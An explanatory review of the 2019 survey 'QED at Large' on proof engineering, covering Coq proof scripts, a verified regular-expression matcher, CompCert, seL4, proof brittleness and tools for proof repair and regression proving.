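# "QED at Large": the 2019 survey of proof engineering by Ringer, Palmskog, Sergey, Gligoric and Tatlock

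## What is proof engineering, and what does the survey cover?

Proof engineering is software engineering for proofs. It covers the theories, techniques and tools people use to build and maintain large machine-checked proofs, most of which show that a program does what it should. The proofs about CompCert, a C compiler, ran to tens of thousands of lines, and those about seL4, an operating-system kernel, ran to hundreds of thousands. Proofs of that size need much of what large programs need, including libraries, style rules and a quick way to find out what the last change broke. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, 2019) surveys the research on these needs, which had been scattered across many fields and venues.

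### Proving a program correct

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which a person writes a formal proof, partly by automation, and the computer checks it. Verifying a program starts with a specification, a formal statement of what that program is supposed to do. For a sorting program, the specification might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the items of the input. The proof engineer writes the program (or a model of it) in the assistant's language, states the theorem that the output meets the specification for every input, and then proves it.

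Hardly anyone writes out every logical step. The usual way is to give tactics, commands that reduce a proof goal to simpler goals or solve it, and the sequence of tactics is the proof script. Ringer and colleagues show a small one in Coq, a proof assistant based on dependent type theory, which its developers have since renamed Rocq. The theorem is that appending the empty list to any list `l` gives back `l`, and the script is one line:

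`intros. induction l; auto. simpl. rewrite IHl. auto.`

The first tactic introduces the list. The second splits the proof into two cases, an empty list and a list with one more element at the front, and `auto` proves the empty case. The remaining tactics simplify the other case and prove it using the induction hypothesis `IHl`, the assumption that the theorem holds for the shorter list.

When Coq runs this script, it constructs a proof object, the full formal proof in the rules of the logic. Here the object is a function that applies the induction principle for lists to a base case and a step case. It is longer than the script and much harder to read. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then checks the object. In Coq, this check is type-checking. According to the Rocq Prover manual, a proof is a term whose type corresponds to the statement of the theorem, and the kernel verifies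 that the term has that type.

This arrangement lets people experiment freely with automation. A buggy tactic may waste time, but the kernel rejects any faulty proof object it builds. The kernel has to be simple enough for people to trust directly. Otherwise, as Barendregt (2007) pointed out in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, one would need a tool to check the checker, another to check that tool, and so on.

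A test runs the program on one input, whereas the theorem covers all inputs, even when there are infinitely many. But the theorem holds only relative to the specification, and only if everything in the trusted computing base is right: the proof checker, any models of the hardware, and the unverified components around the program. Because a test runs the real program on the real machine, it can reveal false assumptions about either.

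### The survey's example: matching regular expressions

Ringer and colleagues show the whole process on a small problem, deciding whether a string matches a regular expression. A regular expression is a pattern for strings. For example, `a*b` stands for any number of a's, possibly none, followed by one b, so it matches "aaab" but not "aba".

The specification comes first. An expression is **0**, which no string matches; **1**, which only the empty string matches; a single character; a choice r₁ + r₂; a sequence r₁·r₂; or a repetition r\*. Inductive rules then define what matching means. The ones that matter for `a*b` are these:

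- A character matches itself.
- If s matches r₁ and s′ matches r₂, then s followed by s′ matches r₁·r₂.
- The empty string matches r\*.
- If s matches r and s′ matches r\*, then s followed by s′ matches r\*.

The derivation that "aaab" matches `a*b` starts with the empty string, which matches `a*` by the third rule. The fourth rule puts an "a" in front, and two more uses of it give "aaa". Since "b" matches `b`, the second rule joins the two parts. No such derivation exists for "ab" and `b*`, because any non-empty string that matches `b*` must start with a b.

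In Coq the expressions become a datatype with six constructors, strings become lists of characters, and each matching rule becomes a constructor of an inductive relation called `r_match`. The rule for sequences, for instance, turns into

`r_match s r1 → r_match s' r2 → r_match (s ++ s') (r_times r1 r2)`

where `++` joins two lists. None of this is yet a program. The rules settle what counts as a match, but they give no procedure for finding one, and the obvious procedures are easy to get wrong.

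The example derives from *Proof-directed debugging* (1999), in which Harper wrote a short regular expression matcher that worked "in nearly every case" and then tried to prove it correct on paper. The proof worked until the case for the star, where the matcher calls itself on the same expression with the rest of the string. The proof requires that remainder to be shorter than the original string. But if the expression under the star can match the empty string, the remainder may be the whole string again, and the matcher can loop forever. Testing expressions like `a*b` on thousands of strings would never reveal this. Harper kept the code but restricted the claim to expressions in which nothing under a star matches the empty string, and added a preliminary step that rewrites any expression into that form.

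Harper's counterexample was itself mistaken. Ten years later, in a corrigendum to *Proof-directed debugging*, Harper (2009) credited Derek Dreyer with noticing that the looping case involves **1**, where the article had **0**. This error, in a seven-page article about finding errors by proof, is a fair argument for having a computer check the steps.

The survey's Coq function follows a simpler matcher from Yi (2006), in *'Proof-directed debugging' revisited for a first-order version*, written for first-year students. Yi's first draft also cannot be proved correct. It rejects "b" for `a*b` because it does not allow the part before the b to be empty. The corrected version tries two routes whenever a sequence begins with a starred expression. For `a*b` and "aaab", one route is to match the whole string with `b` alone, which fails. The other is to match the first letter with `a` and the remaining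 "aab" with `a*b`. Repeating this step leaves "ab" and then "b", which `b` alone matches.

What makes the Coq version a verified program is its type. An ordinary matcher returns true or false, and nothing prevents it from returning the wrong one. The Coq function takes a pair `rs`, an expression and a string, and returns a value of type

`{acc_p rs}+{¬ acc_p rs}`

in which `acc_p rs` is the statement that the string matches the expression. A value of this type is either a yes together with a proof of the match or a no together with a proof that there is none. Coq also demands that functions terminate, because a non-terminating one could make the logic inconsistent, so Harper's loop would not have got past it. Ringer and colleagues define the function with an extension of Coq that lets them prove termination separately. In Yi's paper version, every recursive call has a shorter string, or the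 same string and a smaller expression, or, where both sizes stay the same, a smaller left-hand part of the expression.

### Checking the definition

All this shows that the function agrees with `r_match`. No kernel can check whether `r_match` captures what people mean by matching, which Ringer and colleagues call the question of adequacy. They suggest proving a few cases with known answers, such as that "aaab" matches `a*b` and "ab" does not match `b*`. They also connect their function to an existing Coq theory of regular languages by Doczkal and Smolka, and build a second matcher whose type refers to that theory's definition. A mistake in `r_match` would then go unnoticed only if the other theory contained the same mistake.

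The survey's own pages show why one should bother. The informal rule for the star has two premises: s matches r, and s′ matches r\*. Ringer and colleagues print a Coq constructor that has only the second:

`r_match s' (r_star r0) → r_match (s ++ s') (r_star r0)`

If `s` is "ab" and `s'` is the empty string, this constructor makes "ab" match `b*`, because the empty string matches `b*`. That match was supposed to fail. Every string would likewise match every starred expression. The mistake is probably only in the printed text. Under the printed definition, a function that rejects "ab" for `b*` could not have the required type, so Coq would have refused the proof. The printed function and datatype also use different names for the forms of expression, which suggests late editing. The survey's companion website, the Proof Engineering project, links to the complete source code.

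The last step is extraction, in which Coq translates the function into a practical language such as OCaml so that it can run on real strings. Extraction adds to the trusted computing base because the correctness argument for Coq's mechanism is a conventional proof, and OCaml has no complete machine-checked semantics to connect it to. Ringer and colleagues propose testing the extracted matcher on examples where one has an intuition about the answer.

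### Software engineering, with translation

*QED at Large* defines proof engineering as "software engineering for proofs", a field that covers the theories, techniques and tools that let proofs of program correctness scale. The term is older than the survey. Aspinall's *Proof Engineering* uses it for the "construction, maintenance, documentation and presentation of large formal proof developments", an activity that can involve proofs about any subject. The survey instead uses the term for a body of research and concentrates on software, drawing on work in mathematics where its lessons also apply to software.

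*QED at Large* claims that ideas from software engineering need careful adaptation before they work for proofs. Regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after each change, carries over fairly well as regression proving, in which lemmas and their proofs take the place of tests. *A Regression Proof Selection Tool For Coq*, by Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric, describes iCoq, which tracks the dependencies between definitions and proofs to select the proofs that need checking again after a change. This can save considerable time, since full checks of the large projects tabulated in Palmskog's *Regression Proving with Dependent Types* take from tens of minutes to days.

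The next step, deciding which tests to run first, is harder to apply to proofs. The standard measure for tests is statement coverage. A tool can record which of the program's statements each test executes, and the tests that execute the most can run first. Ringer and colleagues say that coverage has no clear analogue for proofs. A lemma holds for all values that satisfy its conditions, which may be complicated, rather than executing on a particular input, so there is no obvious set of statements to count. Dependencies identify the proofs that a change could affect, but they do not measure how much of a program's behaviour a lemma covers.

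### Which tools the survey includes

Ringer and colleagues cover only proof assistants that satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, which they define as producing proof objects that a small kernel can check. Their examples are Coq, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and Agda. They leave out Dafny, ACL2 and Z3 except where a contribution carries over to proof assistants of this kind. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier passes proof obligations to an automatic solver, Z3 is such a solver, and ACL2 is a largely automatic theorem prover.

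It is not clear that the criterion draws this line. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, takes it to mean that the system stores the whole low-level proof so that an independent program can check it later. Coq meets this criterion. Isabelle, which Paulson originally developed, normally follows the design of Robin Milner's LCF system from the 1970s instead. Its theorems are values of a protected type that only the logic's inference rules can create. The system carries out each proof step and then discards it, which saves a great deal of memory but leaves no certificate for an outsider to check. Paulson calls this an alternative to the criterion, "not an implementation of it". The survey partly supports this view. It describes proof objects in Isabelle and HOL Light as "ephemeral", and notes that a variant of Isabelle/HOL can produce explicit ones, though people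 seldom use it.

A looser rule, that every proof must pass through a small trusted core whether or not a record remains, would fit the survey's selection better. Users must still trust the core. Naskrecki, in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, observes that a wrong inference rule breaks a design that keeps no record, that a wrong certificate checker breaks one that does, and that the aim is to concentrate trust in code small enough to inspect.

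The restriction gives the survey a manageable subject. People who use these assistants all write scripts, organise libraries of lemmas and repair proofs after changes, so a technique from one community may help another. They also share a reason for trusting a finished proof. But the restriction excludes a large part of program verification. A Dafny user writes specifications and annotations into the code and leaves most of the proving to a solver. This removes some of the labour the survey describes but creates other problems, such as a proof that stops working because the solver's search took another path. The restriction also excludes ACL2, which has a long record in industrial hardware verification and large proof libraries to maintain. Someone choosing between these approaches for a product won't find them compared in the survey.

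### How the survey came about

When the survey appeared, Talia Ringer and Zachary Tatlock were at the University of Washington, Karl Palmskog and Milos Gligoric were at the University of Texas at Austin, and Ilya Sergey was at Yale-NUS College and the National University of Singapore. In a message to Isabelle users, Ringer (2019) said that most of the authors came from the Coq community and that help from Isabelle users had been crucial for adequate coverage. Even with that help, the survey's examples lean towards Coq.

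Ringer (2019) writes in *Proof Engineering Survey Paper* that the survey took two years, during which the authors read hundreds of papers and consulted dozens of experts. It has about 120 pages of text and another 60 of references. They wrote it because people had been using the term "proof engineering" for a while, and they thought it "time to really define the field".

The survey has eight chapters. After the introduction and the regular-expression example, chapter three argues that proof engineering matters, citing verified compilers, operating systems and distributed systems as evidence. Chapter four covers the history and logical foundations of proof assistants and what their users have to trust. The main body consists of chapter five on languages and automation, chapter six on organising proofs so that they scale, and chapter seven on day-to-day development and how proofs change over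 time. Many sections in these three chapters end with open problems, and chapter eight discusses future work across the field. The references include blog posts, invited talks and online documents alongside journal papers, because the design decisions behind a big verification project were often not recorded anywhere else.

Ringer does not expect anyone to read the whole survey, and offers separate routes through it for working proof engineers, new researchers, tool developers and others. One route, for entrepreneurs who wonder whether verification is worth the money, covers the introduction and most of chapter three, with a skim of chapters six and seven for a cost-benefit analysis. These readers may be disappointed, because the section on productivity and cost estimation is less than a page long.

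The journal *Foundations and Trends in Programming Languages* published the survey on 3 September 2019. On 30 March 2020, Ringer (2020) announced a free arXiv version with the same content and said that later versions would include corrections from the public errata. The errata list mistakes and omissions, such as the mechanisms for making definitions in the HOL family of proof assistants. Readers can report errors through GitHub, and Ringer advises anyone citing the survey to check the errata first for papers the survey missed.

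## What does the survey learn from CompCert, seL4 and other large projects?

Ringer and colleagues begin their case for proof engineering with CompCert, the C compiler that Xavier Leroy developed at INRIA, the French computing research institute. His first paper on it, from 2006, won an award ten years later for having "heralded a new age of 'big verification'".

### What CompCert's theorem covers

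Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a version of CompCert that translates a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code, in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Every language has a formal semantics and every pass has its own proof. The proofs combine into one theorem about all the passes.

If the compiler accepts a source program that never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the compiled code behaves as the source program's semantics prescribes. "Behaviour" here means the program's trace of inputs and outputs, together with whether it terminates or runs forever.

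As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem, so only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people care about. The theorem also does not cover running time or memory use. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, assumes infinite memory, so a compiled program can still run out of stack space on a real machine.

Leroy requires only that the source program allow every behaviour of the compiled code, provided the source program cannot go wrong. He does not require both to have exactly the same behaviours, because C lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression. If `f` prints "f" and `g` prints "g", then `f() + g()` may print "fg" or "gf", and the compiled code needs to do only one of these. He adds the condition because a compiler may delete a division whose result the program never uses,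 even if the source program would have gone wrong there by dividing by zero.

### Forward and backward simulation

A backward simulation proves this requirement directly. It relates states of the compiled program to states of the source program and shows that every step the compiled program takes matches something the source program could have done. This is awkward when one source operation becomes several machine instructions, because the proof must then handle states partway through the operation, which have no counterpart in the source program.

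In a forward simulation, for each step the source program takes, the compiled code can take steps that produce the same inputs and outputs and end in a related state. This is generally much easier to prove, since the proof can follow the source program's execution.

By itself, a forward simulation shows only that the compiled code can behave like the source program; the code might have other behaviours too. A deterministic target language rules this out, because the compiled code then has only one behaviour. If the source program has behaviour B, the simulation shows that the compiled code has B as well, so the compiled code does only what the source program allows.

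The argument also requires a deterministic environment, in which a program's earlier outputs determine its next inputs. It fails for a source program that can print either "fg" or "gf", because deterministic code can't match both behaviors. Clight, the C subset that CompCert compiles, avoids this problem by fixing the order of evaluation.

Most of the thought in such a proof goes into choosing the relation between states. In register allocation, the compiler replaces an unlimited number of temporary variables with a few processor registers and stack locations. Leroy's relation requires a temporary to have the same value as its assigned location only while the temporary is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. If the relation required this of every temporary, two temporaries could never share a register, which would defeat the purpose of register allocation. With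 Leroy's relation, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

The algorithm that assigns the locations runs as unverified OCaml code. A small checker inspects each assignment and stops the compilation if two conflicting temporaries share a location. Leroy proved the checker correct in Coq, which is much easier than verifying the algorithm.

Some compiler passes delete steps, so the simulation has to let the source program take a step while the compiled code takes none. The simulation could then hold even if the source program looped forever through deleted steps and the compiled code never took another step. Leroy prevents this by attaching a measure to source states that must decrease whenever the compiled code might not take a step. The measure cannot decrease forever, so the compiled code must eventually take one.

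Ringer and colleagues report that the original CompCert development was about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13% was functionality and 87% was specifications and proofs, or 6.7 lines of specification and proof for each line of compiler. These figures are for the 2006 version, which lacked a working front end for C. For the later version with a front end, Leroy reports 42,000 lines and about three person-years of work, with a ratio of about 6.1.

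### What Csmith found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables. They compiled it with several compilers, or at several optimisation levels, and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified it.

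This works only if each program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 of unspecified behaviour, and Csmith has to avoid them all or keep them from affecting the result. To do this, it analyses each program while generating it and adds run-time checks.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. In CompCert they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One affected a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. Leroy later extended the verified part of the compiler to cover type conversions like the one in this function.

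Two further bugs led CompCert to produce an instruction with the offset −44432, which does not fit into the instruction's 16-bit field. The formal semantics of PowerPC assembly had left out the limit on the field's size, so the proof could not rule the instruction out. The assembler rejected it, and no wrong program resulted. Ringer and colleagues correctly write that Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, but this error was in the definitions on which the proof depended.

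The bug counts for GCC and LLVM are weak evidence that CompCert is more reliable, although the survey compares them with CompCert's zero to support that claim. Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, and the LLVM developers fixed bugs quickly, which made it easier to find more. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, the newest LLVM version produced wrong code at a rate of 0.0002%, against 0.0054% for the newest GCC, although LLVM had far more reported bugs. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than either, so there are fewer places where bugs could occur.

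The kind of bug found is better evidence. Csmith mainly tests the middle end, the part of a compiler that transforms and optimises the program. It found middle-end bugs in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had found no case of CompCert's development version generating wrong code. This result does not extend to floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, because Csmith did not generate them.

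### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that keeps as little code as possible in the processor's privileged mode. Any bug in privileged code can damage the whole system. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs in Isabelle/HOL. At the top is an abstract specification of what the kernel does. Below it is an executable specification, which the team translated automatically from a prototype in the functional language Haskell, and below that the C code.

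The seL4 team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement means that the more abstract description allows every behaviour of the more concrete one. These proofs start from the concrete side, which is the backward direction in CompCert's terms, although refinement researchers often call the technique forward simulation. The abstract specification leaves some choices open, and the C code does not have to support every option.

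Refinement made the security proofs take much less work. The team proved that the kernel enforces access control, so programs cannot change data or gain rights without authorisation. They had to prove this only for the abstract specification, because refinement ensured that it also held for the C code. Confidentiality was harder because code can refine a specification and still leak secrets. For example, if the specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1, the code can return one bit of another program's secret. The team first had to make the abstract specification deterministic, which took about one and a half person-years.

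The survey gives two figures for seL4, 20 person-years and 480,000 lines, but is inconsistent about when the proof reached that length. Ringer and colleagues date the line count to 2014 in chapter one but attach it to the initial correctness proofs in chapter three. Chapter one is right, since Klein and colleagues write in 2014 of "now 480 000 lines", after almost a decade of additions and maintenance. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the original proof at 200,000 lines, for 7,500 verified lines of C.

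The 20 person-years do belong to the initial proof. Klein and colleagues list these efforts:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Functional correctness proof | 20.5 |
| Proof of an optimised path for messages between programs | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Verification of the compiled binary | 2.0 |
| Model of access rights and its refinement proof | 2.0 |
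| Total | 31.2 |

Proving seL4 correct took about nine times as much work as building it. But nine of the proof's 20.5 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. They put the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for a lower level of assurance. Their 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they say was a typo.

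The verification also found 144 defects in the kernel's C code. Student projects and an effort to port the kernel to another processor had found 16 others before the verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many would have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

### Other systems and practical use

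CompCert and seL4 are the survey's largest examples, but Ringer and colleagues describe dozens of others:

- CakeML is a variant of the programming language Standard ML with a compiler verified in HOL4. Its developers applied the compiler to itself to obtain a verified version in machine code.
- The CertiKOS project built operating-system kernels in Coq as a series of abstraction layers, each with its own specification. One of them is a concurrent kernel for x86 processors with fine-grained locking.
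- FSCQ is a file system with a Coq proof that covers what happens to stored data after a crash.
- Verdi is a Coq framework for distributed systems. Its users proved the main correctness property of Raft, an algorithm by which a group of servers agree on a sequence of operations, and drew design lessons from the work.

The survey covers practical use briefly. Engineers have used CompCert to compile flight-control software, and a company sells it for embedded systems. BoringSSL, Google Chrome's cryptographic library, had recently begun to include fast C code with correctness proofs in Coq. Engineers use seL4 in industrial control systems, aircraft and cars. CompCert now also compiles for ARM, RISC-V and x86 processors, and its users include makers of emergency power generators.

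These adoptions show that some companies found the verified software good enough to use, but not how many failures the proofs prevented. BoringSSL may be the most informative case, since it put verified code on a huge number of ordinary computers without anyone having to replace a whole compiler or operating system.

### What people still have to trust

Ringer and colleagues adopt Ramana Kumar's division of the trusted computing base into formal models, components without a formal model, and proof-checking tools. For CompCert, the models are the semantics of Clight and of PowerPC assembly. In the 2009 version, the unverified components included the parser, the assembler and the linker. The tools are Coq and the software that turns the Coq functions into a running compiler.

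For seL4, Klein and colleagues still assume that the hand-written assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct. They originally had to trust the C compiler too, but later removed this assumption by proving that the kernel's binary refines the C code. That proof relies on automatic solvers outside Isabelle/HOL, so users have to trust the solvers instead of the compiler.

Leroy thinks the proof assistant is probably the least worrying part and the semantics perhaps the most delicate. The missing size limit in the PowerPC semantics supports his view. He suggests having experts review the definitions, testing executable versions, and proving connections to independently developed semantics. Readers can also judge more easily whether the seL4 security theorems express what was intended, because "No program can read another's data without permission" is much closer to what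 a customer wants than a long description of every system call.

Even reading a theorem requires some trust. "QED at Large" reports Freek Wiedijk's argument that a proof assistant should be able to read back every formula it prints. He showed that current assistants do not fully meet this standard, so the formula on the screen may differ from the one the kernel checked.

CompCert depends on extraction, the unverified translation from Coq to OCaml, and on the OCaml compiler. The survey describes two projects that offer a verified route. Œuf compiles a subset of Coq's language to Cminor, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CertiCoq, unfinished in 2019, aims to compile the full language by way of Clight. Both still depend partly on extraction, because they use CompCert for the remaining steps and the CompCert program is itself extracted from Coq. Users of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL can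 instead compile verified functions through CakeML, which has a verified machine-code version of its own compiler.

### A later survey of deployed systems

According to Ringer and colleagues, proof assistants have had their strongest practical impact in systems software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) covers every kind of verification, including the automatic tools that the earlier survey mostly excludes. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues circulated a questionnaire, searched the literature and identified 65 candidates, and their table lists 32 systems.

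The table supports the earlier claim about proof assistants. Of the 32 systems, 15 used Coq, Isabelle or HOL4, and nine of those are compilers or operating-system kernels. But none of the seven systems in aeronautics, transport and nuclear power did. Several of these seven were written in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for verification, including the British air-traffic control system iFACTS, which has about 250,000 lines of code. Someone who read only *QED at Large* would underestimate how much verified software was already in service in these industries.

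Huang and colleagues count a system as "deployed" if several users run it in production, but also if it is merely available on the web. This includes research prototypes alongside iFACTS and seL4, so the number of systems is weak evidence of how widely industry uses verification.

The later survey is more useful on effort, which "QED at Large" barely discusses. The projects in its table range from well under one person-year for HACL*, a cryptographic library, to 250 person-years for the software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. It lists CompCert at six person-years, twice Leroy's figure for the 2009 version, and seL4 at 31.2, the total of all the work in the table above. These figures are hard to compare because some include tool-building and later extensions and others may not. Both surveys also concentrate on projects that produced a verified system. Neither reports how many teams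 gave up, which a company would want to know before starting a proof.

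## Why do large proofs break, and what does the survey offer against it?

The effort figures for CompCert and seL4 mostly cover the first proof. Programs keep changing afterward, and their proofs have to change too. Ringer and colleagues call the main obstacle proof brittleness, meaning that a minor change to a single definition or theorem can break many of the proofs that depend on it.

They take their example from Woos, Wilcox and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. The theorem, called `eg`, concerns two functions f and g and a property P. It assumes that P holds of g(x) for every x, and that f(x) = g(x) for every x. It concludes that P holds of f(x) for every x. This Coq script proves it:

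`unfold eg. intros. rewrite H0. auto.`

The first tactic replaces the name `eg` with the statement it stands for. The second moves the assumptions into the list of known facts. The script doesn't name them, so Coq calls them `H` and `H0`. Then `rewrite H0` uses the equation to turn f(x) into g(x) in the goal, and `auto` finishes the proof from the other assumption.

Suppose someone now wants the theorem to conclude that a second property, Q, also holds for f(x). They add the assumption that P(g(x)) implies Q(g(x)) between the two old ones. The new assumption is now named `H0` and the equation `H1`, so the script fails even though the argument has hardly changed. Replacing `H0` with `H1` in the script fixes it, but another such change would break it again.

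Woos and colleagues instead replace `rewrite H0` with `find_rewrite`, a tactic that searches the known facts for an equation and rewrites with it. The new script proves both versions of the theorem. They call tactics like this structural, because adding or reordering assumptions should not affect them. Naming assumptions by hand also helps, but someone then has to update the names whenever the assumptions change. Structural tactics can still break. If two facts match the pattern a tactic looks for, Coq's tactic language picks one by its position in the list, so adding an equation may make the tactic use the wrong fact.

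### Writing proofs that survive changes

Woos and colleagues worked out their advice while verifying the Raft algorithm. Their program has 530 lines of code, and the proof has 50,000. The proof establishes 90 invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the system can reach. Proving one invariant often meant strengthening others. When they changed plans while working on the first invariant, they had to update nearly every line written so far.

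One remedy is to hide definitions behind interfaces, as programmers do. A programmer can call a function without knowing how it works, but someone proving a theorem about it needs facts about its behavior, so the interface has to include lemmas. One lemma in the Raft proof states that the timeout handler never modifies a server's log, the list of commands it has received. If the handler changes but still doesn't modify the log, proofs that use only this lemma continue to work. This approach requires writing more lemmas. It is hard to predict which facts later proofs will need, and many of the Raft lemmas overlap.

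The team also put each invariant's statement in a separate file from its proof. Coq normally rechecks every proof that depends on an edited one, but with this separation it rechecks the dependent proofs only when a statement changes. This made rechecking after an edit more than 100 times faster. A final run still has to connect the statements to their proofs and rule out circular arguments.

An affinity lemma shows that properties of one part of a system also hold for a related part. For the proof, the Raft team kept a record of every entry that had ever been in a server's log. If a property holds for all entries in the logs, it also holds for the recorded entries, because each of them was once in a log. The team proved this once for all properties of entries, so it no longer had to prove each fact about the record separately. Such lemmas are useful only where parts of a system are related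 in this way and someone notices the relationship.

The best measurement in *Planning for Change* concerns a custom induction principle. Proving an invariant means showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The team's principle divides a step into pieces, such as handling a message or executing commands, and requires each piece to preserve the invariant by itself, so the individual proofs don't depend on the order of the pieces. After finishing the verification, the team swapped two functions so that clients would get their answers sooner. They had to reprove the principle, which took about three hours and fixed all of the roughly 85 internal invariants at once. Five invariants about externally visible events did not use the principle, and fixing them took about as long. Woos and colleagues admit that this was close to a best case, and that they were eager to make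 the change partly because they expected the proofs to be easy.

In his Coq textbook, Adam Chlipala recommends much heavier automation, with tactics written for the particular program. After a change, the proof engineer updates the tactic, and the many scripts that call it can stay as they are. But these tactics take a lot of work to write up front. They can also produce very large proof objects that Coq is slow to check, and when a tactic fails, it is hard to find out why. Ringer and colleagues think simpler proof objects and better debugging tools could reduce the last two problems. Woos and colleagues settled for lighter automation.

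### Eight years of changes to seL4

The layers of specification in seL4 also protect its proofs from changes. A change to the C code that doesn't alter the design should affect only the proof that connects the code to the executable specification. The optimised message path, for example, required changes mainly in that proof.

Klein and colleagues cannot give a general formula for the cost of a change, but they report some examples from a project history that runs from 2004 to 2012:

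| Change | Work to make it | Work to update the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls | A day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

A reply capability is a single-use right to answer a message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many conditions, and the original design had carefully confined these operations. The team now had to prove the conditions for many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions did not hold, so it had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and reprove them for the whole kernel. The change touched less than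 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

The number of lines changed is therefore a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. The number of invariants it disturbs matters more. A new feature can also require a lot of work even if it leaves the old invariants nearly intact. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, for example, added many new invariants, which every operation in the kernel had to preserve.

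Both of the labor-intensive examples date from before July 2009, when the team completed the first full proof. They show how much work it takes to redesign a system during verification, but are weaker evidence about upkeep afterwards. After 2009 the team rechecked the proofs automatically at every commit. Kernel developers tried changes in an experimental branch and moved them into the main version only after talking to the verification team.

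This slowed some improvements. By 2014 the verified message path took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the remaining optimisations, but doubt that all of them are worth the work. Elphinstone and Heiser, whom the survey quotes, called the proof "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". But the verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a frequent reason to change a program.

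### Checking only what a change affects

The length of a proof does not predict how long regression proving will take. In Palmskog's list of projects, CompCert's 40,000 lines take tens of minutes to check, while BilbyFS, a verified file system with 14,000 lines, takes days.

iCoq, the tool that selects proofs by their dependencies, detects changes by comparing checksums of files, definitions and proof scripts. Celik, Palmskog and Gligoric, in *ICOQ* (2017), tested it on the revision histories of several large Coq projects. It was up to 10 times faster than checking each version from scratch. Compared with the usual method, which reuses earlier results but selects whole files, it was up to three times faster. These are the largest savings, so a typical edit may gain less.

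iCoq runs the selected proofs one after another. Running them at the same time is easier than running tests in parallel, because checking one proof cannot interfere with checking another. Palmskog, Celik and Gligoric combined selection with parallel checking in *piCoq* (2018), and the combination consistently beat the other methods they tried. All of these tools shorten the wait for bad news. Someone still has to fix the proofs that fail.

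### Repairing a broken proof

The `H0` problem is simple to fix after it breaks a proof. CoqPIE, an editor for Coq, can replay the proof and rename any assumption whose automatic name has changed. Proof repair tools are for changes that also alter a theorem's statement. PUMPKIN PATCH, a Coq tool from 2018, learns a repair from one example.

Suppose a library lemma used to conclude that n ≤ p + 1, and its maintainers have strengthened it to n ≤ p. Proofs that expect the old conclusion may now fail. With PUMPKIN PATCH, the repair goes like this:

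1. The proof engineer fixes one of the broken proofs by hand.
2. The tool compares the old and new proof objects and looks for the part that accounts for the change in the specification.
3. It generalises that part into a patch that no longer depends on the example. Here the patch is a function that turns any proof of n ≤ p into a proof of n ≤ p + 1.
4. The engineer uses the patch in the other broken proofs, and Coq's kernel checks the results.

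If the maintainers had weakened the lemma from n ≤ p to n ≤ p + 1, no such function would exist, because the new conclusion does not imply the old one. Each proof would then need a new argument, or its theorem might have become false. This is roughly what happened with seL4's reply capabilities, and a tool that only adapts old proofs could not have saved that person-year of work.

Ringer and colleagues argue that proofs suit automatic repair better than ordinary programs do. They cite a review that found many patches from program repair tools were wrong. A program often has only a few tests to judge a patch by, whereas a broken proof comes with the theorem it should prove. In 2019, the proof repair tool PUMPKIN PATCH handled only simple changes and had only preliminary support for applying its patches automatically. A similar tool called Chick applied the changes it found, but its method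 used only the syntax of the terms.

### Moving proofs from lists to vectors

Sometimes the theorem stays the same and the data type changes. In Coq, a list can have any length, while a length-indexed vector has its length in its type. A function that returns a vector's first element can require a length of at least one, so that the type checker rejects empty vectors. But a project that switches from lists to vectors can't apply its lemmas about lists to the vectors, even basic ones such as the fact that appending the empty list changes nothing.

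DEVOID (2019), another Coq tool by Ringer and colleagues, carries these lemmas over. It relies on an ornament, a description of how one type adds information to another while keeping the same inductive structure. For example, vectors add a length to lists. No ornament relates lists to trees, because trees branch and so have a different inductive structure.

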